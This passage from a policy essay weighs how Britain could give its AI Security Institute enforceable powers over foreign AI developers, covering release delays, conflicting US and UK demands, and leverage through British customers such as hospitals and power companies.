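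This seems better than a single body, mainly because it removes AISI's dependence on goodwill without making every technical conversation a legal one. The drawback is that the regulator would need enough engineers of its own to understand AISI's warnings and defend its decisions in court, and some of them would come from AISI.

### Powers over foreign companies

The main practical objection to any of these powers is that, as the committee notes, most developers of the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Smith adds that Britain has no general-purpose model developer of its own, so it depends on foreign companies for the tools its businesses use and for some of the tools that find security flaws. If the rules are too burdensome, a company can launch elsewhere first.

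Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. These delays happened before Britain had any such power over AI developers, so they are weak evidence of what the clause would do. If the clause raised Britain's rate to the EU's, about four more releases in every hundred would arrive late or not at all. That estimate is rough, because privacy and competition laws also delay products in Europe.

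The average delay matters less than which models are delayed. A late image generator would inconvenience some designers, but a delay to the best model for finding security flaws could leave British hospitals exposed to attackers who already had it. A law could reduce this risk by giving AISI a fixed period for its tests, after which the company could release the model unless the regulator had objected.

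Broad powers could also subject a company to conflicting demands from two governments. Suppose the US government expects to see a model before any of its partners do, and British law requires the company to show it to AISI at the same time. The company would probably show the US government first. Britain would then have to punish an American company for following its own government's wishes, only months after Trump threatened the EU with tariffs over a fine on Google.

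Britain can best influence AI developers through their British customers. It could tell power companies and hospitals not to use a model that AISI has not been able to test, which would give a large developer that wants those contracts a reason to cooperate. This approach is much weaker against a developer that gives its model away. That developer may not know that a British firm has downloaded the model, earns nothing from the firm and may have no office in Britain, so the regulator would have to deal with the British firm instead.
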